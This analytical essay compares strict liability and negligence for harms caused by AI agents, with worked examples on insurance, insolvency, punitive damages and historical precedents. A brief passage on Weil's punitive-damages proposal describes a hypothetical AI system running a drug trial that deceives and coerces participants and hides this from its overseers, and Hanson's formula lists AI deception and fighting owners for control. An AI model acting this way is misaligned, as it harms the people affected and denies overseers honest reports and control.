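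Legislatures often grant waivers because they already think a technology is valuable, so Ball's list does not show that the waivers caused the innovation. Testing that would require comparing similar technologies under different liability rules. The argument also combines several kinds of liability, but strict liability to strangers for misbehaviour would cost a developer much less than letting every customer sue over every disappointing result.

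Ball wants developers to keep some responsibility. He suggests that AI systems could negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an agent, with terms that depend on the risk, in exchange for protection from tort claims. A florist might get much more generous terms than a hospital. Prices set this way would reflect risk more precisely than one price for everyone. But a reader of his essay objected that a contract cannot settle what a developer owes to someone who never signed it. Ball's contracts could include compensation for third parties, though the developer and its customer would have little reason to make it generous unless the law required them to.

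Van der Merwe and colleagues are more cautious. They say that strict liability is more likely than negligence to discourage useful innovation, but they also credit it with important benefits and call for more research on how best to combine the two. Weil replied in 2025 that if AI is as promising as its supporters believe, people will still invest in it even if developers must pay for the harm it causes. This is a good answer to the fear that liability would end AI development, but it doesn't show that developers would keep offering every service whose benefits exceed its risks.

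### Use that moves to other suppliers

Strict liability works only on suppliers who expect to pay damages. Suppose a foreign company with no assets that victims can reach offers the same tasks for $3, a dollar more than they cost at home because its service is slower. When strict liability raises the domestic price to $4, buyers switch to the foreign company and choose 7 million tasks. The resulting 70 accidents cost strangers $14m, and nobody compensates them. Compared with negligence, strict liability prevents 10 accidents but adds $7m to the cost of production, and net welfare falls from $16m to $10.5m.

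If the foreign tasks cost more than $4, nobody would switch, and strict liability would work as intended. Even if some buyers can switch, strict liability is still better than negligence as long as those buyers make up less than about a quarter of the market. Regulated businesses and those with sensitive data may find it hard to change suppliers, but other customers could switch easily.

Weil points out that a developer remains liable for harm it causes in a country with strict rules even if it moves its headquarters abroad. But he concedes that victims may be unable to collect if the developer has few assets in that country, as already happens with many cyberattacks. He suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments, particularly one between the United States and China, though he doubts it would be practical.

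Published weights create a similar difficulty, since users can download a model and run it themselves without paying anyone for liability. Ramakrishnan quotes the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who predicted in April 2026, when the company had a new model with powerful hacking abilities, that Chinese open-source models would match it within a year and a half.

Making the business that uses the agent liable would close much of this gap. If an Ohio company runs a foreign model, an Ohio court can make it pay for the damage the agent does, because the company has assets there. The foreign task would then cost the company $5, including $2 in expected damages, and the domestic one would again be cheaper at $4. This works only if victims can trace an accident to the company that ran the agent and that company can pay.

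Use can also move to developers who are too optimistic about their own systems. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn of a kind of winner's curse, in which the companies that deploy most eagerly are those that judge their models safest, however irrationally. Suppose one developer believes its expected harm is $0.50 a task when the true figure is $2. It would charge $2.50, take the whole market from developers charging $4, and run 7.5 million tasks. It would lose $1.50 a task, or about $11m a year, and might not realise this until the first large claims arrived. Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance, so that an insurer with its own money at stake would also have to estimate the risk.

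## Would strict liability make developers look for better precautions, or stop looking?

An insurer can only estimate an AI system's risk, but developers may be able to lower it by looking for precautions that nobody knows about yet. Weil thinks this favours strict liability. A developer that pays for all the harm its systems do gains by discovering new ways to prevent it, whereas negligence liability, he argues, only makes developers adopt safety practices that are already well established. He notes that van der Merwe and colleagues, who disagree with him about much else, accept this point.

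### What a discovery is worth

In the basic example, each task costs $2 to produce and causes $2 of expected harm, and buyers want 6 million tasks under strict liability. Suppose a developer discovers a training method that halves the risk at no extra cost. Under strict liability, its cost falls from $4 to $3 a task, while its rivals still have to charge $4. By charging slightly less than $4, it can run all 6 million tasks and earn almost $6m a year. It could earn about as much by licensing the method to its rivals for $1 a task. If every developer used the method for free, the price would fall to $3 and net welfare would rise by $6.5m, so the discoverer's reward is close to the discovery's value to society.

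Under negligence, buyers take 8 million tasks and the method would prevent $8m of harm to strangers a year. But a developer that already takes reasonable care pays no damages, so the method saves it nothing. A developer's discovery can even raise its own costs, because once the monitoring tool that costs $0.50 a task exists, any developer that doesn't use it is careless.

This comparison assumes that courts judge developers by what the industry already does, but courts sometimes require more. Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, cite *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which Learned Hand found tugboat owners at fault for not supplying radios, although few other owners supplied them. If courts treated a developer as careless for refusing a licence that cost less than the harm it prevented, the inventor could charge rivals almost $1 a task under negligence too. The price would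 be about $3, buyers would take 7 million tasks, and the inventor would earn about $7m, slightly more than under strict liability. This requires courts to learn about the method and accept that it works before most of the industry uses it. Under strict liability, rivals buy the licence because it lowers their damages, whether or not courts know about the method.

### Making the manufacturer pay for what is left

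Guerra and colleagues formally modelled this incentive for accidents caused by a robot's decisions, as when a surgical robot mistakes healthy tissue for a tumour. The manufacturer, the operator and the potential victim can all affect the risk. Under the rule they propose, *manufacturer residual liability*, a careless operator pays for the accident and a careless victim bears the loss. If both were careful, the manufacturer pays, whether or not the robot was defective. They proposed the rule because, as they found in *Liability for robots I*, the law had no general rule for such accidents.

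A manufacturer pays for a piece of research once and can use it in every robot, whereas a driver has to take care on every trip. In the model, expected harm is (wz/r)p(x, y)L, where r is what the manufacturer spends, including its safety research, w is how much operators use robots, and z is how much potential victims do the activity that exposes them. The probability p depends on the operator's care x and the victim's care y, and L is the loss. Doubling r halves the expected harm. A manufacturer that pays for the harm chooses r to minimise r + (wz/r)pL. This choice is also best for society, because the last dollar of research prevents exactly one dollar of harm. A manufacturer that pays nothing for accidents minimises r alone, so it does as little research as it can.

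Suppose a developer running 6 million tasks spends $3m a year on research and its systems do $12m of harm, or $2 a task. In this model, spending $6m on research would halve the harm to $6m and cut the total cost from $15m to $12m. Spending $12m would halve the harm again but bring the total back to $15m, so $6m is best. If use grew to 24 million tasks, the best research budget would double to $12m, and expected harm would fall from $1 a task to 50 cents. Research is worth more when there are more tasks to make safer, so strict liability also slightly reduces the benefit of research by reducing the number of tasks.

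Guerra and colleagues doubt that negligence could achieve the same result, because a court can't directly tell how much safer a robot would have been if its manufacturer had done more research. They also prefer holding the manufacturer liable to holding the operator liable. A manufacturer can measure how much each customer uses a robot and charge accordingly, whereas a customer who can't tell how safe a robot is can't easily reward the manufacturer for improving it. As under ordinary strict liability, potential victims have too little reason to limit their own activity, and so do operators unless the manufacturer charges them for each use.

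The paper presents its predictions as conjectures, because no legal system had adopted the rule. It also excludes fully autonomous robots, whose operators have no control over what happens. For those robots, the rule becomes ordinary strict liability with a defence when the victim was careless, and this version is probably a better fit for an AI agent that works unsupervised for hours. The model has a single manufacturer, with no rivals that could copy its research.

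### Discoveries that rivals can copy

If every developer can copy the new training method immediately, everyone's cost falls to $3 and competition lowers the price to $3. The discoverer has paid for the research and earns no more than before. Suppose the method costs $20m to discover and stays useful for ten years. It is worth about $65m to society, but a developer that could keep it to itself for only two years wouldn't look for it, because it would earn only $12m. Safety research is often easy to copy. Chen, Wen and Kirchner published their work on reducing ten kinds of misbehaviour, so any rival can try the same approach.

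When there are only a few developers, each gains something from a discovery even if all of them copy it. In the earlier case of five identical developers, each would earn $1m a year when a task costs $4 and $1.36m when it costs $3. Together they would gain $1.8m a year from a discovery worth about $6.3m a year to society. They would gain nothing under negligence if courts looked only at existing practice. Strict liability therefore encourages more research than negligence in this case, but still too little.

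Weil recognises this problem and suggests prizes, other subsidies and direct government investment in safety research. These would be easier to design than subsidies for AI's wider benefits because research is a one-off cost, so a prize doesn't need to grow with the number of tasks. Strict liability would still help, because it would give every developer a reason to use the winning method.

### The misalignment tax and waiting

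AI researchers use the term *alignment tax* for the extra money and time it takes to build systems that reliably do what their developers intend. Gabriel Weil, interviewed on the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, describes liability as a *misalignment tax* and hopes it will be the larger of the two. For the monitoring tool, the alignment tax is 50 cents a task, and paying it reduces the misalignment tax by $1. Weil contrasts liability with a tax on model size, which a developer would owe however much alignment research it did.

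As long as no precaution works, the misalignment tax falls on careful and careless developers alike, as a general tax on AI would. But a developer can reduce the misalignment tax by discovering a precaution that works, or by waiting until someone else does. In the AXRP interview, Weil says that if a developer believes releasing a system would create a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, he wants the developer to wait six months for better interpretability tools, which help researchers see how a model reaches its outputs. He wants developers to be as cautious as they would be if they owned the world. At $10m a life, a figure that American regulators use, a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of $80bn, and a developer that had to count that loss would accept a long delay.

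Waiting also makes sense for some smaller risks. Suppose that training and testing a new model carries a one-off expected harm of $30m, that better isolation methods due in six months would cut this to $10m, and that waiting would cost the developer $12m in lost profit. Under strict liability, the developer waits, because $10m in expected harm plus $12m in lost profit is less than $30m. Under negligence, it goes ahead if it is using the best methods available, unless a court would treat waiting as a reasonable precaution. The developer doesn't need to wait for tasks that are already worth more than $4 to their buyers, because it can sell those now and install the better method when it arrives.

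A developer's lost profit is a poor measure of what society loses from delay. If customers switched to a rival during the six months, the developer might lose $25m, and it would then go ahead even under strict liability because $35m is more than $30m. Society would lose much less than $25m, because the customers would still be getting the service. If there were no rival, the customers would lose too, and the developer would ignore their loss. Weil suggests antitrust exemptions and international agreements to make competing developers less hasty. Waiting also helps only if someone is doing the research. If every developer leaves it to its rivals, there will be no better tools after six months.

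### Reasons not to investigate

Ramakrishnan argues that tort suits add to the reasons companies already have not to investigate the dangers of their products. A test that reveals a danger can help a victim prove that the product caused an injury. It also shows that the company knew about the danger, which may lead to punitive damages. He thinks the problem could be worse for AI than for cars or chemicals, because regulators can make manufacturers of those products test them and report the risks. He also mentions that California and New York have passed laws requiring developers of the most advanced models to adopt safety protocols, so that contrast is weakening.

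These pressures exist under either liability rule, but what a developer's records show matters in different ways:

| What the records show | Under negligence | Under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| The system caused the harm | The developer pays only if it was also careless | The developer pays |
| The developer knew of the danger | Helps to prove carelessness and may lead to punitive damages | May lead to punitive damages |
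| The developer tested thoroughly | Helps its defence | Helps only against punitive damages |
| A new precaution works | Courts may start to require it | Using it reduces future damages |

Strict liability makes proof of the developer's fault less important, though Ramakrishnan expects juries to keep awarding more against companies that behaved badly. It also makes proof of causation more dangerous to the developer, which he thinks could make strict liability worse than negligence overall.

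Suppose a developer suspects its model has a flaw that would do $10m of harm. If it doesn't investigate, only half the victims will be able to trace their losses to the model, so it expects to pay $5m under strict liability. If it investigates and can fix the flaw, it pays nothing. If it finds that it can't fix the flaw and keeps selling the model, its test results will allow every victim to prove their case, and it will pay $10m. Investigating therefore saves the developer money only if the chance of a fix is more than 50%. Strict liability encourages a developer to study flaws it expects to fix, but may discourage it from studying those it expects to be unable to fix, which are also the flaws for which the argument about deployment matters most.

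Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. When a model runs on the developer's servers, logs may show that an attacker used it, but victims of an attack with a downloaded copy will often struggle to prove which model was involved. Suppose the model would do $10m of harm if kept on the developer's servers, with victims able to trace 90 per cent of it, and $15m if published, with victims able to trace 40 per cent. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $9m if it keeps the model on its servers and $6m if it publishes the weights, so publishing reduces its expected liability while increasing the harm. Under negligence, a careful developer that keeps the model on its servers pays nothing, while publishing the weights without a good reason might count as careless.

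Ramakrishnan's example involves a criminal, so strict liability for misbehaviour would not cover it, but victims would have the same difficulty proving causation if an agent misbehaved on its own after someone downloaded it. Courts often accept weaker proof of causation when a defendant was plainly careless. Under strict liability, he expects them either to keep doing so without admitting it or, more speculatively, to reject more claims.

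Guerra and colleagues expect liability to improve record-keeping. Under their rule, a manufacturer avoids paying if it can prove the operator was careless, so it has a reason to install the equivalent of a black box. For AI, the same log might show both that the agent deleted the files and that the customer ignored a warning. Developers have more reason to keep such logs when their customers are often at fault, so the incentive is weaker for agents that work alone, because their customers have fewer chances to make mistakes. Insurers could also give developers a reason to learn more about their models' risks. In the AXRP interview, Weil suggests insurers could use safety tests to decide which models to cover and at what price.

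### What lawsuits reveal

A negligence trial may also produce information that a strict liability trial doesn't. In the 1990s, some doctors' organisations asked governments to replace negligence with strict liability for medical accidents, even though patients would then have won more cases. Jacob and Shapira, in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules*, attribute this to doctors' concern for their reputations. In a negligence trial, the court examines whether the doctor could have avoided the harm and how the doctor compares with others in the profession, whereas in a strict liability trial it establishes only that the treatment caused the harm. They cite evidence from David Dranove and colleagues that obstetricians whom courts found negligent later treated fewer privately insured patients and more patients on government insurance, which pays less.

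Jacob and Shapira conclude that a negligence rule can reduce the activity of dangerous firms by driving away their customers, and that it may suit new technologies better than strict liability. After a Tesla driver died while using Autopilot in 2016, press reports blamed the system and the company's shares fell 3 per cent in a day. Seven months later, a government investigation found no defect and attributed the crash to the driver, and coverage became much more favourable. Jacob and Shapira think fault-based lawsuits could provide such corrections more dependably than regulators, whose resources are limited.

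They accept that the argument is weaker for misbehaviour that harms strangers, because strangers weren't buying from the developer in the first place. Customers might still care. If an agent broke into another company, a business considering that agent would want to know whether its developer had ignored warnings. But if no precaution works, every trial would find that the developer couldn't have avoided the harm, so customers couldn't learn from trials which developer is safer. They can sometimes learn this from accident counts. If two developers each ran 3 million tasks a year and one had 60 accidents while the other had 30, customers could conclude that the second was probably safer. But a developer running 100,000 tasks might have one accident or none by chance, so its count would be much less informative.

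Trials can also help rival developers. In *Tort Law as a Public Good* (2016), Hemel argues that the tort system produces public information about the costs and benefits of precautions, partly because opposing sides test each other's claims. Strict liability trials would produce less of this information because courts wouldn't need to ask which precautions were available. However, a company that fears an inquiry into its precautions has a reason to settle in secret. Jacob and Shapira suggest that after a certain number of similar complaints, courts should release the basic details of earlier cases.

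### How to tell which effect is larger

No legal system has yet applied strict liability to AI misbehaviour for long enough to show whether it leads to more safety research or less. To find out, outside evaluators would need to run the same tests on every developer's models before and after strict liability took effect, and insurers or victims would need to record accidents independently. Counting the dangers that developers reported wouldn't be enough, because the number would fall whether systems became safer or developers stopped looking.

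Comparing kinds of failure would be more useful than comparing states with different laws, which would reveal little about research because developers sell the same models everywhere. Suppose a law made developers strictly liable when agents damaged strangers' systems, but not when chatbots gave their own users bad advice. If Weil is right, research spending should rise faster on the first problem than on the second, and outside tests should show more improvement on the first. If the effect that concerns Ramakrishnan is larger, developers should run fewer tests for failures they don't know how to fix, delete logs sooner and publish more weights.

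## What if the harm is more than the developer can pay?

Suppose that releasing a new model carries a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and that its developer has assets of $100bn. The expected harm is $10bn. But the developer can't lose more than it owns, so under strict liability it expects to pay only 1 per cent of $100bn, or $1bn. The liability charge is a tenth of what it should be. If the release would earn the developer $4bn before liability and benefit its customers by another $2bn, the developer will go ahead, although society loses $4bn on average.

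Economists call people or firms *judgment-proof* if they cannot pay the full damages they owe. Weil points out in the magazine Noema that once the harm is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care how much larger it gets. Its owners may not expect to lose even the $100bn if they think the government will rescue the company. Cristian Trout argues in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that governments cannot credibly promise not to rescue a critical industry after a disaster.

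### Why poorer developers face a weaker charge

The less a developer owns, the less of the harm it expects to pay for. Each of these developers creates the same 1 per cent risk of $1 trillion of harm:

| Developer's assets | Expected payment | Share of the $10bn expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $10bn | 100% |
| $100bn | $1bn | 10% |
| $5bn | $50m | 0.5% |
| $500m | $5m | 0.05% |

Limits on what developers can pay also give those with less money a competitive advantage. Suppose the harm in the example of the $2 task comes from rare disasters, with one task in a billion doing $2bn of damage. The expected harm is still $2 a task and the right price is still $4. A developer with $1bn expects to pay $1 a task in damages and charges $3. One with $100m expects to pay 10 cents, charges $2.10 and takes the market. Buyers then choose 7.9 million tasks instead of the 6 million they would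 choose at $4. Strict liability raises net welfare by only $0.2m, a tenth of what it would gain if developers could pay in full.

A rich developer could move its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets, if courts let it. So strict liability may not reduce dangerous activity much, and may shift it to the companies least able to compensate victims. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem among firms.

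### Does negligence work better near bankruptcy?

Ramakrishnan thinks that possible insolvency is a reason to prefer negligence over strict liability. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in one of two ways, each with a 1 per cent chance of disaster. A disaster would do $1 trillion of property damage with the first release and $5 trillion with the second, which is considerably more profitable. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, choosing the less dangerous release might persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care, which would let it keep its assets.

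He adds that a company's lawyers could use this argument to persuade its managers to follow the best safety practices. Under strict liability, the lawyers could not promise any protection in return.

In his second example, a developer with $5bn could cause $200bn of harm. Spending $10m on safety cuts the risk from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, spending $50m cuts it to 0.5 per cent, and spending $200m cuts it to 0.1 per cent. Spending $200m would be best for society. Under strict liability, the developer spends $10m, because a 1 per cent chance of losing its $5bn adds an expected loss of $50m, for a total cost of $60m. The other two options would cost it more.

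Under negligence, the developer would spend $50m if that were enough to satisfy a jury, since it would save the $60m. But if juries insisted on the $200m programme, it would still spend only $10m, because immunity from liability isn't worth $200m to it. Developers would need about $30bn in assets for the best programme to be worth buying under negligence, compared with $37.5bn under strict liability. Ramakrishnan is right that negligence does better here, but the difference is small.

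His argument also depends on the developer having a precaution it could take. Suppose it can only release the model or not release it. If a jury would find the release reasonable, the developer pays nothing under negligence and $1bn under strict liability, which is less than the harm but better than nothing. If a jury would find the release careless, the developer loses its assets under both rules. In neither case does negligence discourage the release more than strict liability does.

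Negligence could still do better than strict liability at limiting the size of a release. Suppose a developer has $100bn and a disaster would cost more than that. If a wider release raised the chance of the disaster from 1 per cent to 2 per cent, the developer's expected payment under strict liability would rise by $1bn. If it instead made the disaster five times larger, the expected payment would not change, and strict liability would do nothing to discourage the wider release. Negligence would give the developer a reason to choose the smaller release, but only if juries were willing to decide how many users were too many.

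### Punitive damages for near misses

Courts cannot collect $1 trillion from a developer after a disaster. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (January 2024), Weil therefore proposes making developers pay for the risk earlier, when they cause accidents that could easily have been much worse. The developer would pay compensation for the harm it did, plus punitive damages for the uninsurable harm it risked.

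Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its human overseers. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm, or $10m in total. Suppose the jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected harm from that risk is $2bn, which would be divided among the participants as punitive damages of $20m each.

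Weil wants developers to expect, before releasing a system, to pay about as much as the harm they expect it to cause. His numbers achieve this only if a near miss is certain to happen and reach court. If the chance of that is 25 per cent, the developer expects to pay $500m in punitive damages for a $2bn risk. The award would have to be $8bn, or $80m for each participant, to bring the expected payment up to $2bn.

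His formula, which he explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, leaves some doubt about whether courts would make this adjustment. The punitive damages for one plaintiff are

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

Here N is the expected uninsurable harm, CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. EP measures how much precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk, and EA is the average of that measure over all the compensable harm. If EP and EA are equal, the last term is 1.

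If CT is the harm expected before release, it is 25 per cent of $10m, or $2.5m. Each participant's share is then 4 per cent and the award is $80m, which is the correct amount. But Weil then describes estimating CT as working out how much compensable harm the system has actually done. That is $10m, which makes each share 1 per cent and each award $20m. Applied this way, the formula does not increase awards to account for the chance that no near miss ever leads to a lawsuit. Courts could correct this by using the expected figure, but juries would then also have to estimate how likely a near miss had been.

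A larger award might again be more than the developer can pay. The developer with $5bn could pay $2bn in punitive damages but not $8bn. If the risk were a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, damages for the expected deaths would be $80bn, which would bankrupt all but the richest companies even without any adjustment.

American courts would also have to change their practice. They normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which would be hard to prove in most AI cases, and they hesitate to award a high multiple of the compensation. In the clinical trial the multiple is 200. Weil says state courts have the power to make these changes, but legislatures could too.

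Trout doubts that the awards would make developers more careful even if courts allowed them. He thinks that accidents correlated with catastrophic risk may be hard to find, that juries would estimate the correlation inconsistently, and that developers might see good lawyers as a safer investment than safety research. Weil replies that any policy for reducing AI risk needs some estimate of that risk, and that a jury has the advantage of seeing how the system failed. He also argues in the AXRP interview that juries' errors matter little if they aren't biased in one direction, because developers respond to the damages they expect on average.

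That reply doesn't help if near misses are rare. Weil concedes that developers who are confident there will be no near misses may take too much risk. In the breaches of 2026, AI systems did limited damage in ways that revealed a wider danger, but other dangerous systems may not give such a warning. A developer could also spend its safety budget on preventing small accidents while leaving the chance of a large one unchanged. The formula is meant to discourage this by giving larger awards for injuries closely connected to the uninsurable risk, but a developer that prevented every small accident would pay nothing.

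### Hanson's formula

The economist Robin Hanson earlier proposed a similar scheme in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is slang for an AI system suddenly becoming far more powerful, for instance by improving itself. Hanson recommends strict liability because proper care is hard to judge for unfamiliar activities, such as using dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. He would add punitive damages where harm may go unpunished, and require liability insurance where the harm may exceed the wealth of those responsible.

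He calculates damages with a fixed formula, D = (M + H) × F^N, to limit the discretion of judges and juries. H is the harm done, M is a fixed sum, F is a multiplier greater than 1, and N is the number of conditions, out of eight, that contributed to the harm. The conditions include the system improving itself, intentionally deceiving people and fighting its owners for control.

If M is zero, F is 6 and three conditions contributed to the $10m of harm in Weil's clinical trial, Hanson's formula gives damages of about $2.2bn, close to Weil's figure. A fourth contributing condition would raise damages to about $13bn, even if it had not made a catastrophe six times more likely. Weil objects that many of the conditions are matters of degree, and that there is no good reason to give them equal weight. Hanson's formula would be more predictable than Weil's if courts could agree on whether each condition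 was met. It would also discourage particular kinds of AI, such as systems that modify themselves, more than AI in general.

In the forum post *foom liability*, one reader of Hanson's proposal at first thought it amounted to a near-total ban on artificial general intelligence, but on reflection preferred it to a pause. The reader suggested requiring the most ambitious developers to insure against damages of $10bn to $100bn.

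### Compulsory insurance

Developers pay insurance premiums before any disaster happens, so insurance can correct for liability's weaker effect on poorer developers. If the developer with $100m insured the whole $2bn loss at $2 a task, it would have the same costs as a richer developer, the price would be $4 and buyers would buy 6 million tasks.

The law would have to require this insurance, because a company with $100m has no reason to pay $2 a task to cover a loss that would cost it only 10 cents a task. The law could instead require each developer to hold at least $2bn in assets. Economists disagree about which requirement gives injurers better reasons to take care, but this matters less when precautions don't work. The requirements then differ mainly in who can stay in business. An asset requirement would exclude the developer with $100m, while an insurance requirement would let it continue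 if its customers were willing to pay $4.

Trout notes that insurers usually find it harder to judge how careful their customers are than how much activity they carry out. So insurers may be better at charging for scale than at improving safety, provided they can estimate the risk of each task, which is hard to do for AI. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that experts at a Congressional Internet Caucus event in October 2026 warned that the technology is changing quickly and that different companies' systems may share the same vulnerabilities. An insurer normally relies on most of its customers not having accidents in the same year. If one flaw affected several developers at once, their insurer would face all their claims together.

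Insurers also offer far less cover than the largest risks require. Weil said in 2024 that policies usually covered at most about $10bn, enough to pay for roughly 1,000 deaths, although his paper assumed that insurers could cover up to $1 trillion. Trout wrote in December 2025 that policies typically exclude the kind of catastrophic risks that AI developers create. Requiring developers to buy $10bn of cover would make them pay in full for a $10bn disaster, but would add only $100m to the charge for a 1 per cent risk of a $1 trillion disaster.

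Weil proposes combining insurance with punitive damages. Courts would start with a low threshold and treat any risk above it as uninsurable, counting it towards punitive damages. If a developer showed that it could buy $100bn of cover, the threshold would rise to $100bn. This would give developers a reason to seek more insurance, and insurers might discover how large a risk they can cover. Weil has also suggested tying licences to insurance.

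Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks but says it did not fund his research, doubts that such a market would form without government help. He recommends a narrow requirement covering only catastrophic risks, with a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it insures. He would not let each developer set up its own insurer, since the risk would stay with the same company. Competing insurers sometimes undercharge to win customers, which would make the liability charge too low again. A single insurer would avoid this but could charge too much, so Trout has also suggested regulating premiums.

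### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear plant operators to buy liability insurance and limits how much they must pay after an accident. If the damage exceeds one operator's insurance, the others contribute up to a fixed amount for each reactor. The public bears the risk of losses above the overall limit.

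*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) recommends a similar arrangement for AI. Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable for events that caused, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Nobody else in the supply chain would be liable, so insurers could commit all their funds to one policyholder for each system. Developers' liability would be capped, and they would have to buy insurance up to the cap.

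A cap seems to encourage risk-taking, but Trout points out that bankruptcy already limits what a developer can lose. A cap set well above the developer's assets, with insurance to match, would therefore raise the charge. Suppose the cap were $200bn, a figure Trout mentions, and that insurers could somehow provide that much. For a 1 per cent risk of $1 trillion of harm, the charges would be:

| Rule | Developer with $100bn | Developer with $5bn |
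|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | $1bn | $50m |
| Strict liability and $10bn of compulsory cover | $1.1bn | $150m |
| $200bn cap, fully insured | $2bn | $2bn |
| Full expected harm | $10bn | $10bn |

The capped scheme doubles the charge for the richer developer and multiplies it by 40 for the poorer one, which would probably cancel its release. But the charge still leaves out four-fifths of the expected harm. Trout defends the cap partly because premiums would otherwise be prohibitive, and partly because AI may bring large benefits that developers are not paid for. He also argues that a cap much higher than $200bn would be unlikely to make developers more careful and would only reduce their activity. If precautions don't work, however, reducing activity is the main thing liability can do, so his argument becomes a reason for a higher cap unless the external benefits are large enough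 to justify the lower one.

Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI. He says regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, so the public takes on little risk by bearing losses above the liability cap. He thinks no rules short of a ban could make AI similarly safe, so he wants developers to bear the risk of catastrophe, either directly or through insurers. In his view, Price-Anderson makes sense only as a way to compensate victims. He also notes that the regulations that accompanied it, which Congress strengthened in 1974, have almost entirely stifled nuclear energy development, so the industry's record is weak evidence of what capped liability does on its own.

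Trout replies that insurers have done more than pay claims. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, sends specialised engineers to inspect plants and make recommendations to operators. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that a mutual insurer requires its members to join, once got a utility's chief executive dismissed by telling the board and the regulator about warnings he had ignored. These methods work only when inspectors can recognise a danger and managers can fix it. If nobody knows how to prevent an AI failure, insurers could do little except raise the premium or advise the developer not to release the model.

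The government also sold nuclear operators an indemnity, a promise to cover some of their liability in return for a fee. It calculated the fee by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed rate. Trout criticises this because operators could reduce the fee only by building a smaller plant. But for an activity that care cannot make safer, a fee based on size is about right, as long as the rate reflects the risk.

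For AI risks that no insurer will cover, Trout proposes a compulsory government indemnity with fees based on estimates of risk. To estimate the risk, the government would survey experts, including the developers, and pay more for answers that are more common than the respondents predicted. This method, the Bayesian Truth Serum, is meant to reward honesty. The government could also ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee, which would remove the developer's reason to understate the danger. Trout would charge the fee for each training run, based on the computing power used. This would discourage developers from training large models, but the fee would not rise with the number of tasks a model carried out after release.

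## What happened to other activities that could not be made safe?

Trout's fee on training runs and the liability charge on the $2 task are proposals, so their effects on AI are predictions. But courts and legislatures have changed who pays for accidents in several older industries, and economists have measured the effects. In some of these industries, producers could do little more to prevent the harm, as when a properly made vaccine injures a child.

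### Factories and coal mines

Before 1911, an American worker hurt on the job normally had to prove the employer had been negligent. The employer could still avoid paying by showing that the worker had accepted the risk, been careless, or been hurt by a fellow worker's mistake. Between 1911 and 1921, 43 states switched to workers' compensation, which makes employers pay for accidents at work whoever was at fault. It comes close to strict liability, although it replaced at most two-thirds of a worker's lost wages.

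According to *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000), the family of a worker killed on the job could expect about half a year's earnings on average before workers' compensation, because many families received nothing. Under workers' compensation, the payments were worth between about two and eight years' earnings in most states.

Fishback and Kantor describe a 1976 study in which Chelius compared deaths from machinery accidents in 26 states between 1900 and 1940. After allowing for each state's safety regulations, he found that workers' compensation reduced these deaths. But he divided the deaths by the state's whole labour force, so his results cannot show whether employers took more care or used fewer machines. Buffum reanalysed the same data in 1992 with more control variables, and in some versions of his test the fall was smaller and could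 have been due to chance.

Fishback studied the 23 leading coal states from 1903 to 1930 and found that the death rate among coal miners was 28 per cent higher under workers' compensation, after allowing for coal prices, mining regulations, coal-cutting machines and strikes. That is about one extra death a year for every 690 miners. Buffum found a rise of 19 per cent in a slightly different sample. Better reporting might explain part of the rise, though a death is hard to conceal.

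Fishback and Kantor attribute the difference to how easily employers could prevent accidents. A factory owner could put guards on blades, and a foreman could see 60 workers in two hours. In a mine, seeing that many took a day, and many deaths came from roofs that fell on miners working alone. Mining companies paid by the ton, so a miner earned more by loading coal before he propped up the roof. Once his family could count on compensation, he had less reason to set the props first. Employers could have hired enough supervisors to check every miner constantly, but paying for the extra accidents was cheaper.

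Employers therefore had no precaution against roof falls worth paying for, which is roughly the position Weil describes for AI developers. The law affected safety through the miners, who did have a worthwhile precaution. It is unclear whether the charge also led companies to mine less coal, because the studies measured deaths, not output. The charge was probably too small to have much effect on output. At the accident rates typical of manufacturing, the new benefits cost between 0.9 and 2.9 per cent of a worker's annual earnings in the first year of each state's law, and employers recovered some of this by paying non-union workers less. In the $2 example, by contrast, damages double the cost of a task.

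Fishback and Kantor conclude that miners were no worse off, because they took the extra risks in return for higher earnings and better insurance. That reasoning applies to people who have a contract with whoever creates the danger, but a company gets nothing in exchange for the risk that someone else's AI agent will break into its server.

### Childhood vaccines

Vaccines cause rare injuries, including permanent disability and death, even when their manufacturers make no mistake. In *Vaccines and Product Liability* (*Regulation*, 1985), the law professor Edmund Kitch wrote that virtually all medical authorities thought the benefits far outweighed these harms, but warned that court decisions could make existing and promising new vaccines unavailable, intermittently or altogether.

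Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. According to LSU Law Center's *The Vaccine Compensation Act*, people injured by a vaccine must first apply to a federal compensation programme, which Congress funded from a tax on vaccine sales and general taxes. They can reject the programme's award and sue the manufacturer instead. The act replaced much of manufacturers' unpredictable liability costs with a fixed tax on each dose.

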